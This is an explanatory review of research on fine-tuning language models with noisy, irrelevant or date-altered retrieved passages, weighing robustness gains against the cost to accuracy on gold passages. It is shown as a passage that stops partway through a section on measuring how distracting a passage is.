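# Training Language Models on Noisy or Partly False Context: Robustness Gains and the Cost to Clean Accuracy

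## What is noisy context, and why put it in training data?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many systems built on these models add text, called context, to the prompt alongside the user's question for the model to use in its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system automatically fetches pieces of this text, called passages, from the web or a private document collection. Search systems make mistakes and documents contain errors, so some context is noisy, meaning that it includes passages that are off topic, out of date or false. One remedy is to include noisy passages in the fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt an already trained model to a task, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite them. However, a model that learns to ignore bad passages might ignore good ones too.

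### Two sources for one answer

A model with a passage in its prompt can answer from parametric knowledge, which training has stored in its weights, or from contextual knowledge, which the passage supplies. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses these terms. Closed-book accuracy is the model's accuracy without a passage.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows both sources in a small experiment. It gave four open models one-sentence documents and asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The models answered Paris after a sentence naming Paris as the capital, and Tokyo after one naming Tokyo. After an irrelevant sentence, such as one about Ottawa or snow on the hills, they answered Paris from their weights. They fitted this pattern in at least 92 percent of runs, except that the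 smaller OLMo model often refused to answer after an irrelevant sentence. But the prompt had told them to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge, and to ignore an irrelevant one.

With longer and more realistic passages, the model often fails to fall back on its weights and does worse than with no passage. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly on its own, but incorrectly when given a passage about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who is known for playing a different character. Across five question-answering benchmarks, adding the top Google result lowered the model's accuracy on two, and adding a random passage lowered it on all five.

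Larger models of that period had the same weakness. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output. GPT-4 scored 71.1 with no passage and 90.0 with a passage that contained the answer. With a passage that was on topic but lacked the answer, it scored 52.5, even though the prompt told it to use its own knowledge when the passage was unhelpful.

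Newer models have improved unevenly. By 2025, at least one strong model had little trouble with irrelevant text but was still often misled by false text. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) gave several models four-option questions about listed companies. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025 and since superseded. On founding year and industry, irrelevant text spoiled at most 4 percent of the answers that GPT-5 had got right unaided. A false passage (another company's description with the name swapped) spoiled 53 to 68 percent of them, depending on the group of stock indices. Irrelevant text affected Claude Sonnet 4 far more, spoiling 64 to 80 percent of its correct answers on founding year.

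### Five versions of one passage

"Noisy" covers passages that have little in common. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several of them with the question "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?", whose correct answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Here are five possible passages for that question, one of them altered only in its date.

| Type of passage | Example | Correct answer still in it? |
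|---|---|---|
| Gold | "Time" is the fourth track on Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*, released in March 1973. | Yes |
| Perturbed (wrong date) | "Time" is the fourth track on Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*, released in August 1921. | Yes |
| Counterfactual (wrong answer) | "Time" is the fourth track on Pink Floyd's album *Wish You Were Here*, released in March 1973. | No |
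| Distracting (on the topic, no answer) | Pink Floyd formed in London in 1965 and became one of the best-known progressive rock bands. | No |
| Irrelevant | Nirvana formed in Aberdeen, Washington, in 1987. | No |

The last column matters more than the first. The passage with the wrong date is plainly false, but a model can still answer correctly by copying the album title from it. This is answer-preserving noise, an alteration that leaves the correct answer readable. A model that is completely unable to resist falsehoods can still score well on such passages, because the false detail doesn't change the answer. The other three flawed passages don't give the correct answer, so the model has to produce it from its weights.

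Whether an alteration preserves the answer depends on the question as well as the edit. If the question is when the album came out, the passage dated 1921 becomes counterfactual. This matters for work such as *Context Matters* (Schumacher, Haji and colleagues, 2024), which replaced every date in a passage with a random one and left the rest unchanged.

Researchers produce the other types just as mechanically. For a counterfactual passage, they usually replace the answer in a gold passage with another name, as *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for handling context, still does. For a distracting passage, Shen and colleagues chose whichever of the top ten search results overlapped least with the answer. For an irrelevant passage, Yoran and colleagues used the top search result for a different question.

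Early evidence supports separating useful context from noisy context by whether it contains the answer. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), adding a retrieved paragraph improved the output of BERT, an early language model, in 17.2 percent of cases, and the paragraph contained the answer in most of them (14.0 of the 17.2 points). The output got worse in 6.3 percent of cases, and the paragraph lacked the answer in most of those (3.9 of the 6.3 points).

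However, when a prompt holds several passages, a model can answer wrongly even if one of them contains the correct answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, tested Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions and got 51.6 percent accuracy with no passage and 86.6 percent with a gold one. Spelling errors lowered the second figure only to 84.0, and strings of meaningless words raised it to 89.9. Adding a counterfactual passage beside the gold one cut it to 45.6, below the score with no passage. Averaging results for spelling errors and contradictions into a single "noise" figure would hide the harm caused by contradictions.

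### Two meanings of "clean"

Clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered context, but researchers start from two different kinds of unaltered context.

*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a gold passage, which contains the correct answer, as its clean condition. Tu and colleagues instead start from the top five results of an ordinary search over Wikipedia and replace some of them with flawed documents. Their unaltered condition is the original five results, including any search errors.

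The gap between the two can be large. Fang and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, and kept the 1,833 of 3,610 test questions for which at least two passages contained the answer. For the rest, roughly half, the supposedly clean search results included at most one passage that did.

So when a model trained on noisy passages improves on ordinary search results, it may just be coping better with the noise already in those results. That gain is useful to anyone running a search-based system, but it is poor evidence that the model still uses gold passages as well as it did before. A larger gain on bad passages could hide a small loss on good ones, so checking for that loss requires a test on gold passages.

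### What a robust model would do

Yoran and colleagues defined robustness in words: a relevant passage should improve the model's performance, and an irrelevant one should not hurt it. Shen and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the context, $a$ a possible answer and $a^*$ the correct one. Then

$$
p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) =
\begin{cases}
\delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\
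p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The symbol $\delta$ puts all the probability on the correct answer. The model should return the answer if it is in the passage, and otherwise behave exactly as if there were no passage. The upper line applies to the gold Pink Floyd passage and the one with the wrong date, and the lower line applies to the other three.

The lower line is a modest target. A model with 30 percent closed-book accuracy can be perfectly robust and still get 70 percent of the questions wrong when the passage is bad. Some developers would rather the model decline to answer in that case. Shen and colleagues object that declining limits the system to its search engine's accuracy and wastes the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Their objection seems right for well-known facts, but much less so for questions about last week's news.

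A harder problem is that the condition $a^* \in c$ refers to the correct answer, which the model does not have. The passages naming *The Dark Side of the Moon* and *Wish You Were Here* are equally fluent and specific. A model can tell which is correct only if its weights or another passage already favour one album. If the model has not seen the fact before, nothing in the two passages shows which is gold and which is counterfactual, and fine-tuning cannot change that. Distracting and irrelevant passages are easier to identify because a careful reader can see that they do not answer the question.

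### Fine-tuning on flawed passages

Each training example contains a question, a passage and a target answer, which the model should learn to produce. Yoran and colleagues used a typical recipe. They took existing pairs of questions and answers and attached to each question the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. The target was always the correct answer. For simple questions, 1,000 examples were enough, and training took a few hours at most. They also dropped questions that a much larger model could not answer unaided, to avoid training their own model to make things up.

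Training then adjusts the weights to make the target more probable. In the form Fang and colleagues give, the quantity to minimise for a target $y$ with $|y|$ tokens is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The sum runs over the answer only. No term marks the passage as good or bad, although Fang and colleagues, like Tu and colleagues, add a separate task in which the model classifies passages by type. Without such a task, the only signal is whether copying from the passage would have produced the target.

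The main reason for putting flawed passages into the data is to keep the model from learning only to copy. If every training passage contains the target, copying always works, and the model has no need to learn anything else. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on gold passages alone, its recall with gold passages rose from 68.4 to 78.1, but its recall with distracting passages fell from 33.5 to 11.0. If a distracting passage is paired with a correct target, copying no longer works, and the model can lower its loss only by drawing on its weights. The noise share is the fraction of training examples that are flawed, or of passages within them that are flawed. Measuring the effect of the flawed passages requires a clean-trained baseline, which is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered passages only.

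*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model from the Russian technology company Yandex, shows that the problem is still current. During pretraining, the long first phase that precedes fine-tuning, Yandex had added synthetic questions that the accompanying documents always answered. The model came to rely on documents so heavily that its scores were 30 to 40 percent lower with related documents that lacked the answer than with no documents at all. Adding examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10 percent.

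Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Shen and colleagues often, but not always, found a smaller loss on distracting passages with LoRA, as one might expect if training fewer numbers disturbs the model's existing behavior less. For Llama 2 7B on the same questions, LoRA on gold passages ended at 8.4, slightly worse than full fine-tuning.

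### How to score an answer

The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the target is "The Dark Side of the Moon" and the model answers "The song is on The Dark Side of the Moon, released in 1973." This answer scores 0 on exact match, which requires the output to equal the target, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. It scores 1 on "contains" accuracy, which only requires the target to appear somewhere in the output.

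F1 measures the overlap in words. Precision $P$ is the share of the output's words that belong to the target, here 4 of 10 once the articles are gone. Recall $R$ is the share of the target's words that appear in the output, here 4 of 4. Then

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 1}{1.4} \approx 0.57
$$

A correct answer loses almost half its credit because it is a full sentence. "Contains" accuracy is too lenient, since an answer that names both albums without choosing between them scores 1.

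Schumacher and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning scored 0.857 in "contains" accuracy on relevant passages but only 0.243 in F1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on relevant passages scored 0.807 in "contains" accuracy and 0.870 in F1. Most of the F1 gap is probably due to format, because fine-tuning on short targets teaches a model to give short answers. A higher F1 or exact match score than that of a model without fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The clean-trained baseline is the fairer comparison because it has learned the same format.

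### Before large language models

Researchers tested reading systems on altered passages before today's models existed. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a dataset in which every question has its answer in an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph, and appended one sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For instance, adding a line about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in a "Champ Bowl" to a paragraph about John Elway's Super Bowl victory at 38 made a leading system change its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75 to 36 percent. The added sentences were answer-preserving noise, because the correct answer stayed in the paragraph.

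In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that their models kept repeating answers memorised in training when the passage contained a different answer. To make the models follow the passage, they turned each training example $(q, a, c)$ into $(q, a', c')$ by replacing the answer throughout the passage with another name, and used that name as the target. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany, so the target was Taiwan. Training on the substitutions reduced the repetition of memorised answers to negligible levels and raised F1 by 4 to 7 percent on questions from a different dataset. Yoran and colleagues later worked on the reverse problem.

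## What happens when models are trained on passages with wrong dates?

In June 2024, Schumacher and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on passages in which every date was false, then tested them on passages with the right dates. Accuracy barely changed, and they concluded that training on noisy data does not make a model less accurate on clean data. Their results support this for false dates, which rarely hide the answer. But the models also learned very little from the false dates. When a passage had nothing to do with the question, the fine-tuned models answered only about 1 percent of questions correctly, although two of the three could answer more than 20 percent with no passage.

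### Questions from old newspapers

The questions came from an existing collection, *ArchivalQA*, which Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2021) built from New York Times articles published between January 1987 and June 2007. They marked every named entity in a paragraph (such as a person, place, organization or date) and had a language model write a question with that entity as its answer. After filtering out vague, duplicate and badly formed questions, they kept 532,444. For example, one question is which company Burroughs and Sperry formed when they merged in 1986 (Unisys), and another is which trophy John McEnroe won for the United States in December 1992 (the Davis Cup).

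Schumacher and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the gold passages instead of using the newspaper paragraphs. They gave it each question with its answer, told it to pretend that every answer was correct, and asked for a Wikipedia-style passage that would help someone answer the question. They called the resulting dataset ContextAQA. When they checked 100 passages by hand, three were not entirely correct. The passages are probably easier to use than real search results, because GPT-3.5 wrote each one around a given answer.

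In the perturbed version, random dates replaced the real ones, with years from 1850 to 2024, excluding the true year. The irrelevant passages were about other subjects. For example, one question about the basketball player Tom Heinsohn came with a passage about a governor of Maine.

It is not quite clear whether the models trained on 45,000 or 60,000 questions. The paper describes 60,000, with 7,500 of them set aside for development (choosing the training settings) and 7,500 for testing, which would leave 45,000. However, Wang and colleagues offer a subset of 75,000 questions that mention a time, already split into 60,000 for training, 7,500 for development and 7,500 for testing. Because these numbers match the paper's, the models may well have trained on all 60,000.

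### Five kinds of training and four tests

Schumacher and colleagues trained each model with LoRA for a single pass over one of five training sets: questions with no passage, with gold passages, with perturbed passages, with irrelevant passages, or with a mixture of all four. They then tested every model under each of the four conditions. The table gives "contains" accuracy in percent for three models, with the question placed before the passage in the prompt.

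| Model | Trained on | Tested with no passage | Gold | Perturbed | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No passage | 27.3 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 22.1 |
| | Gold | 22.6 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 1.2 |
| | Perturbed | 22.6 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 1.2 |
| | Irrelevant | 25.7 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 25.9 |
| | Mixture | 25.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-7B | No passage | 10.8 | 73.9 | 69.6 | 15.8 |
| | Gold | 8.1 | 81.5 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
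| | Perturbed | 9.8 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 0.8 |
| | Irrelevant | 7.8 | 55.2 | 40.3 | 17.2 |
| | Mixture | 21.0 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | No passage | 22.6 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 10.1 |
| | Gold | 21.6 | 80.7 | 72.5 | 1.3 |
| | Perturbed | 21.1 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 1.5 |
| | Irrelevant | 23.9 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| | Mixture | 24.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 23.0 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text misquotes several of them and at one point describes 25.2 percent as almost three times 1.2 percent.

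### Accuracy on gold passages

Training on false dates changed accuracy on gold passages only slightly compared with the clean-trained baseline. It fell by 0.7 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Llama, and rose by 1.5 for Gemma. The average change is zero, and differences this small may be due to chance.

Gemma's gain is the least trustworthy of the three. The paper also reports the same experiment with the passage placed before the question, and four of clean-trained Gemma's eight accuracy and F1 scores, including the 81.5 on gold passages, are identical to three decimal places in the two tables. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one table probably contains a copying error.

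The passage-first results in the appendix cover eight models, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama without instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests). Training on false dates lowered accuracy on gold passages for five of the eight and raised it for three, with an average loss of 0.9 points. Two Gemma models without instruction tuning dropped by 5.4 and 2.8 points, while the other six models gained an average of 0.2.

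I don't think those two drops show much harm from false dates. The same Gemma models also did badly after clean training, scoring 64.7 and 56.8 percent on gold passages, so something else was holding them back. After training on the mixture, they scored 80.0 and 81.0 percent.

The paper found a similar pattern on ContextTQE, a second and much smaller dataset. None of the three models in the table lost accuracy on ContextTQE's gold passages after training on false dates. But the dataset has only 75 test questions, each worth 1.3 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

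The evidence therefore supports the conclusion for false dates, at least to within about a point. But the wording is broader than the evidence justifies, because "noise" could also mean a passage that hides or replaces the answer.

### How often the answer is itself a date

A false date makes a passage counterfactual only when the question asks for that date. Wang and colleagues list dates among the five most common answer types in their full collection, alongside people, organizations, places and groups such as nationalities. One question, for example, asks what day Kim Chung Yul died. If many of the questions in ContextAQA asked for dates, it would be impressive that the models scored almost as well on perturbed passages as on gold ones.

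The models in *Context Matters* were probably not trained on passages with wrong dates. The paper's example questions already name a year, and such questions are less likely to ask for one.

The scores also allow a rough estimate. Clean-trained Mistral, which had never practised on false dates, fell only from 83.2 percent on gold passages to 80.0 on perturbed ones. Suppose it answers date questions as well as any others when the date is right, and at its closed-book accuracy of 22.6 percent when the date is wrong. The share of questions with a date as their answer is then at most about

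$$
\frac{83.2 - 80.0}{83.2 - 22.6} \approx 5\%
$$

So for roughly 19 questions in 20, the noise preserved the answer.

Clean-trained models lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points when the dates changed, while models trained on false dates lost at most 1.0. A likely reason is that the year in the question no longer matches the year in the passage. A clean-trained model may treat the mismatch as a sign that the passage describes a different event, and training on false dates would teach it to ignore the mismatch.

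A model that has learned to disregard years could answer wrongly when the year is the only sign that a passage is the wrong one. If someone asks which team won the 1990 World Series and the search system returns a passage about the 1989 one, the model will probably name the 1989 winner. None of the four tests included a passage about the right kind of event in the wrong year, so the table cannot show whether this happens.

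### Irrelevant passages

With an irrelevant passage in the prompt, the models trained on false dates scored 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 percent. The clean-trained models did about as badly, except for Gemma, which scored 7.6 percent. Llama scored 16.0 percent without any fine-tuning, so both kinds of training made it much worse.

Llama retained knowledge of some answers after training on false dates. It answered 21.1 percent of the questions correctly with no passage, but only 1.5 percent with an unrelated passage. During this training, as in clean training, copying from the passage had nearly always produced the target answer.

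Models also gave wrong answers that they had not copied from the context. When asked which college Tom Heinsohn led to a basketball title in 1954, with context about the governor of Maine, clean-trained Llama answered Fordham instead of Holy Cross. Schumacher and colleagues trace Fordham to the model's own knowledge, since Heinsohn often spoke of a high school coach who had played there.

Training only on irrelevant passages produced the opposite failure. Llama scored 24.0 percent with an irrelevant passage, 23.9 with none and 19.5 with a gold one, so it did slightly worse when the passage contained the answer than when there was no passage. Mistral did similarly, scoring 22.2 percent with gold passages. Both models had learned to ignore the passage, because reading it had never helped them reach the target answer. Gemma remained better at using the passage, scoring 55.2 percent with gold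 ones, but this was 26 points below its clean-trained baseline.

Even a small training set can lower a model's score on gold passages. ContextTQE has only 350 training questions, yet Mistral scored 38.6 percent on gold passages after training on irrelevant passages alone, compared with 84.0 percent after clean training. Llama's score fell less, from 88.0 to 66.6 percent, and Gemma's did not fall.

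Training without passages was also risky. Llama's score on gold passages fell from 64.4 percent before fine-tuning to 32.6 percent after training on questions and answers alone. The same training slightly improved Mistral's score and slightly lowered Gemma's.

### Mixing the passages

The mixture avoided both failures. Accuracy with irrelevant passages rose to 25.2 percent for Mistral, 20.0 for Gemma and 23.0 for Llama, within about a point of each model's accuracy with no passage. That is close to the most that Shen and colleagues' definition of robustness requires.

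The three models trained on the mixture scored 82.1, 79.0 and 79.7 percent on gold passages, which is 1.1, 2.5 and 1.0 points below the clean-trained baselines. All three losses are small, but training on false dates alone had produced two small losses and a gain. If the mixture lowered clean accuracy in this experiment, the irrelevant and missing passages are more likely to be the cause than the false dates.

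Whether training on the mixture is worthwhile depends on how often the search system fails. The paper weights its four tests equally, which gives Llama an average gain of 7.4 points over clean training. About three quarters of that gain comes from irrelevant passages, which few real systems return as often as good ones. Still, if every passage is either gold or irrelevant, the mixture beats clean training for Mistral and Llama once more than about 4 percent of passages are irrelevant, and for Gemma once more than about 17 percent are.

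The paper does not give the size of the mixture or the share of each kind of passage in it, so readers cannot copy the recipe exactly. If every question appeared once with each kind of passage, the mixture was four times as large as the other training sets and contained as many gold passages as the clean one. If it was the same size as the others, the models came within 1 to 2.5 points of clean training with perhaps a quarter as many gold passages, which would be a more impressive result.

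The paper's error analysis cannot show where the losses on gold passages came from. Schumacher and colleagues examined 200 questions that the mixture-trained Llama got right and the clean-trained one got wrong. They did not examine the reverse cases, which would show where training on the mixture hurt accuracy.

### Question first or passage first

The same study found that models trained on the mixture did better when the question came before the passage. Averaged over the four tests, Mistral scored 53.6 percent with the question first and 49.2 with the passage first. Llama scored 51.4 and 45.3, and Gemma-7B scored 49.3 and 46.0. The gap was largest for irrelevant passages, where Llama fell from 23.0 to 13.3 percent when the passage came first.

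A plausible explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so when the question comes first, a model can interpret each word of the passage in light of it.

But the comparison may be unfair. The paper's discussion describes models that were trained with the question first and then tested with the passage first, and the scores fit that description. Llama trained only on irrelevant passages scored 24.0 percent on such passages when they came after the question and 8.8 percent when they came before it. If it had been trained with the passage first, it should have learned to ignore the passage there too.

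Llama without fine-tuning, which had not been trained on either order for this task, did not do better with the question first. It averaged 38.9 percent with the question first and 39.7 percent with the passage first. On gold passages, it scored 64.4 percent with the question first and 71.4 percent with the passage first. The evidence that question-first is better in itself is therefore weak, and the safer advice is to use the same order in training and in deployment.

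### From training to prompting

By December 2025, much the same team had replaced fine-tuning with a series of prompts. *RASTeR* (Schumacher, Haji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the question "Who was the first Beatle to die?" and a passage which states that Paul McCartney died in a car crash in 1966 but also credits him with work on albums from 1967 to 1970.

RASTeR first has the model judge whether the passage concerns the subject of the question. If it doesn't, the model answers from its weights alone. If it does, the model checks whether the dates form a possible sequence, fit the period in question, span a realistic length of time and agree with what it learned in training. The model also turns the passage into a list of dated facts, called a temporal knowledge graph. If the dates look wrong, RASTeR deletes them from the list and has the model fill in new ones from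 its weights. The model then answers from the list. RASTeR makes three or four calls to the model per question and uses, on average, 4.6 times as many tokens as a single prompt.

The method flagged 77.1 percent of passages with altered dates as altered, but classified 14.3 percent as sound and 8.5 percent as irrelevant. It also wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of gold passages as altered and classified 4.8 percent as irrelevant. Such errors can lower a cautious system's clean accuracy even without any training.

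Correcting the dates made little difference in a test on 80 questions. On perturbed passages, the full method scored 25.0 percent, compared with 20.0 percent without the correction step, a gain of four correct answers. On gold passages, it scored 73.8 percent with the step and 76.2 percent without it, a loss of two. These differences are too small to establish either effect.

The full method scored 26.3 percent with no passage, so adding a passage with false dates did not help. In ContextAQA, such a passage had helped almost as much as a gold one.

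The difference probably comes from the questions. Schumacher and colleagues used datasets with questions such as "Who coached the team in 2010?", where a passage may list several coaches with their years of service. Changing the years leaves the right name in the passage but removes the only way to identify it, so the passage no longer helps answer the question. Neither paper fine-tuned a model on passages of this kind, so the reassuring result from 2024 does not extend to them.

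Compared with a plain prompt with worked examples, RASTeR raised average accuracy across all four kinds of context from 28.6 to 31.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 9.0 to 23.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The change for Gemma 3 12B, from 29.3 to 29.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

The team also tried invented logistics puzzles, whose answers no model could have memorized, using only gold passages. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.1 percent with RASTeR and 29.2 percent with the plain prompt. It scored 54.2 percent with a prompt simpler than RASTeR, which had it list the dated facts and answer in one step. RASTeR had accepted every passage as relevant, so false alarms did not cause its low score. The paper's explanation is that RASTeR separates building the list from reasoning about it, a design meant for noisy passages that seems to have held the model back on sound ones.

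## Does training on passages that lack the answer hurt the use of passages that contain it?

A passage with a false date usually still contains the answer, but distracting and irrelevant passages don't. Training on those could teach a model to rely on its weights even when a passage contains the answer.

In most of the experiments, training on passages that lack the answer does very little harm. Scores on gold passages, which contain the answer, hold steady when a fifth of the training examples lack it and fall by about one point on average when half do. The largest loss, about 6 points on one benchmark, came from training on passages chosen to be as misleading as possible.

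### A thousand mixed examples

Early evidence comes from Yoran and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random search results. They used 1,000 simple questions from Natural Questions and two sets of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. One question in 2WikiMQA is where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. The model broke each multi-hop question into simpler ones, and the system ran a new search for each. About 500 questions from 2WikiMQA and 400 from StrategyQA produced roughly 1,500 training examples per dataset.

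The table compares this model with one trained without passages and one trained only on top search results. Scores are exact match, except for 2WikiMQA, which uses F1.

| Questions | Trained on | Tested with top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No passages | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| | Top results | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| | Mixture | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
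| 2WikiMQA | No passages | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| | Top results | 66.7 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| | Mixture | 66.9 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | No passages | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| | Top results | 69.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 |
| | Mixture | 70.1 | 68.6 | 69.9 |

When the prompt contained the top result, training on the mixture instead of only on top results changed the score by -0.6, +0.2 and +1.1 points, about as much as scores varied between repeat training runs. When the prompt contained a random passage, the model trained on the mixture scored 2.4 to 4.1 points higher than the one trained only on top results. It also came within 0.6 points of a model trained and tested without passages, so random passages did almost no harm.

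However, these are ordinary search results, so a small loss on gold passages might not show in the average. The model trained on top results was also trained on Google's mistakes, so it is not a clean-trained baseline.

### Raising the noise share to one half

Shen and colleagues avoided both problems in 2024 by training one set of models on gold passages only and testing on gold and distracting passages separately. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, with 7, 13 and 33 billion. The noise share was 0, 20 or 50 percent, and the distracting passages came from the top ten search results.

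The five datasets were AmbigQA (general knowledge), ePQA (products on Amazon), MuSiQue (multi-hop questions), SciQ (science) and TopiOCQA (conversations whose questions depend on earlier ones). Each had about 3,000 training questions and 200 test questions. The total number of training examples stayed fixed, so a noise share of 50 percent halved the number of gold examples.

The table gives recall averaged over the five models after full fine-tuning. The last column shows recall for the same models trained and tested without passages.

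| Dataset | Gold passage, 0% noise | 20% | 50% | Distracting passage, 0% noise | 20% | 50% | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 75.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| ePQA | 80.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| SciQ | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| TopiOCQA | 68.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 45.0 |

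Across all five datasets, recall on gold passages was 70.7 with no noise, 71.7 at 20 percent noise and 70.7 at 50 percent. With LoRA, it was 71.0, 71.6 and 70.2 at the same noise levels. Shen and colleagues concluded that distracting passages in training do not reduce a model's ability to use gold ones and sometimes improve it, especially on MuSiQue.

The improvement on MuSiQue comes from two weak baselines. Llama 2 7B's score on MuSiQue's gold passages fell from 43.6 to 32.7 after full fine-tuning on gold passages, so something went wrong in that run. The 13B model also did unusually badly after clean training. Without these two models' MuSiQue scores, average recall on gold passages still doesn't change at a noise share of 20 percent but falls by 1.0 points at 50 percent. With LoRA, the losses are 0.2 and 1.4 points.

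At a noise share of 50 percent, all three Vicuna models lost recall on MuSiQue's gold passages with both training methods, by an average of 3.6 points with full fine-tuning and 4.0 with LoRA. This is the study's best sign of real harm, but it isn't conclusive. With 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 3 points. Shen and colleagues also tried about a dozen learning rates (the size of each training step) for every run and kept the best result, and they mention no separate set of questions for making that choice.

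The gain on distracting passages is far larger than any of these losses. Average recall rose from 23.3 with no noise to 37.6 at a noise share of 20 percent, and only slightly further, to 40.0, at 50 percent. On these numbers, 20 percent is a better choice than 50 percent unless the search system fails often.

### Why half as many gold examples were enough

Before fine-tuning, the models could already mostly find the answer in a passage that contained it. Clean training raised Llama 2 7B's recall on AmbigQA's gold passages by only about 10 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the format of a task, not new knowledge. A distracting example can teach the format as well as a gold one because its target answer looks the same. The roughly 1,500 gold examples then only need to improve the model's ability to find the answer in the passage.

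Results on training set size support this explanation. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 5,000 to 200,000 examples containing ordinary search results. Accuracy on Natural Questions averaged 58.1 percent with either 5,000 or 20,000 examples and 61.8 percent with 200,000. Since quadrupling the smallest training set didn't change average accuracy, halving the amount of data probably wouldn't change it much, at least for simple questions.

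MuSiQue may be an exception because its questions require the model to combine facts from at least two passages, which is a skill rather than a format. The Vicuna models were much worse at this before training, scoring between 36.6 and 43.7 on gold passages.

### Where robustness stayed incomplete

At a noise share of 50 percent, the models' scores with a distracting passage were within about 4 points of their scores with no passage on AmbigQA and SciQ, and within a point on ePQA. But most ePQA questions have yes-or-no answers and the models knew almost nothing about the products, so they would have had to guess without a passage, and a distracting one could do little to lower their scores.

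The gap was 7 points on TopiOCQA and 6.5 on MuSiQue, where it equaled a third of the models' score with no passage. Shen and colleagues suspect that the models needed more data to handle the longer inputs, since MuSiQue supplies several passages and TopiOCQA includes a whole conversation.

Multi-hop questions also give a bad passage more chances to cause an error. Yoran and colleagues examined errors that low-ranked passages had caused on 2WikiMQA and found that 68 percent were in the answer to an intermediate question. One such mistake can make the final answer wrong even if the model handles every other step correctly.

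### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Shen and colleagues treated all distracting passages alike, but some are much more misleading than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They give a model a question and a passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is

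$$
DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)
$$

A score near 0 means that the model treats the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means that it answers anyway. The measure takes little compute because the model processes the prompt once and doesn't write an answer. But the score also depends on how well the model follows the instruction. The small model Falcon-3-3B often ignored the instruction and answered regardless of what the passage contained, so nearly every passage scored as distracting.

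The team gathered distracting passages in three ways:
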